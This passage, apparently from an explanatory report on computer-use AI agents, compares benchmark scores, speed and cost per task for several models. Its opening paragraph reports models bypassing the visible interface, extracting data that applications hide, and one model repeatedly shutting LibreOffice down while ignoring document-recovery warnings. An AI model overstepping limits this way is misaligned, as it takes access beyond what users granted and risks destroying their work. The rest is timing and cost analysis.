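XLANG Lab also reviewed all 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In about a third of the tasks, the models bypassed the visible interface, and in about 14% they extracted data that an application hides from its user. In one attempt, a model encountered an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice, repeatedly shut the program down, and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

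These are much the same shortcuts that Anthropic called over-eager in February, but here they appeared in tasks that could be completed. Many users wouldn't mind if Claude read a web page's data directly instead of scrolling through it, but they could lose work if it discarded a document that LibreOffice was offering to recover. The rates include both kinds of shortcut and combine two models, so they are a poor measure of how often Claude does harm.

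### Twenty-three minutes and ten dollars

In June, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task at API prices. It completed only a fifth of the tasks, so each finished task cost about $350. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per task, or just under $200 per finished task.

Later models are cheaper to run. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed models on identical virtual machines, using 50 tasks from the original OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0. The scores below include partial credit, and the times and costs are averages per task.

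| Model and effort | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6%, 86 seconds, $0.39 | 52.1%, 23 minutes, $10.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 75.8%, 129 seconds, $0.29 | 39.1%, 33 minutes, $8.86 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8%, 90 seconds, $0.53 | 68.2%, 15 minutes, $6.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6%, 127 seconds, $0.71 | 76.9%, 21 minutes, $8.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6%, 250 seconds, $0.22 | 59.9%, 34 minutes, $2.91 |

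On short tasks, Opus 5 was about as fast as the students who tried the original OSWorld, whose median time was 112 seconds. On long tasks, it was much faster than a person but earned only about half the credit, so a user who has to find and fix its errors may lose the time it saved.

GPT-6 Astra was faster, cheaper and more accurate than Opus 5 on the long tasks when both ran at the same low effort. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test Opus 5 at higher effort on these tasks, but at maximum effort it scores about as well as Astra. OpenAI reports a longer time for Astra, about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, so these times depend heavily on the setup.

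The study also suggests how much slower it is to use the screen than a connector. On the short tasks, Opus 5 needed about 14 rounds of actions, at roughly six seconds each. At that pace, a dozen-step search in Slack would take more than a minute, while Anthropic says a connector takes seconds. The comparison is rough because Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test connectors.

The model, rather than the computer, probably takes up most of those six seconds. With GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the model accounted for about 76 of the 90 seconds per task. The usual test software waits two seconds after each action before it takes a screenshot. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay to a few hundredths of a second or less, Astra took 99 seconds instead of 90, because the screenshots arrived before the programs had reacted. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, Astra received a screenshot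 that didn't show the window and had to request another.

Sending several actions at once helps more. At extra-high effort, limiting Astra to one action per reply raised its time on short tasks from 127 to 183 seconds without changing its score. Claude's August 2026 toolset also allows actions to be grouped. In XLANG Lab's tests, grouping cut Opus 4.8's average number of rounds from 190 to 103, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 18.5% to 20.6%.

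Fable 5.2 generates output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That should shorten long tasks if the model doesn't also write more or take more steps.
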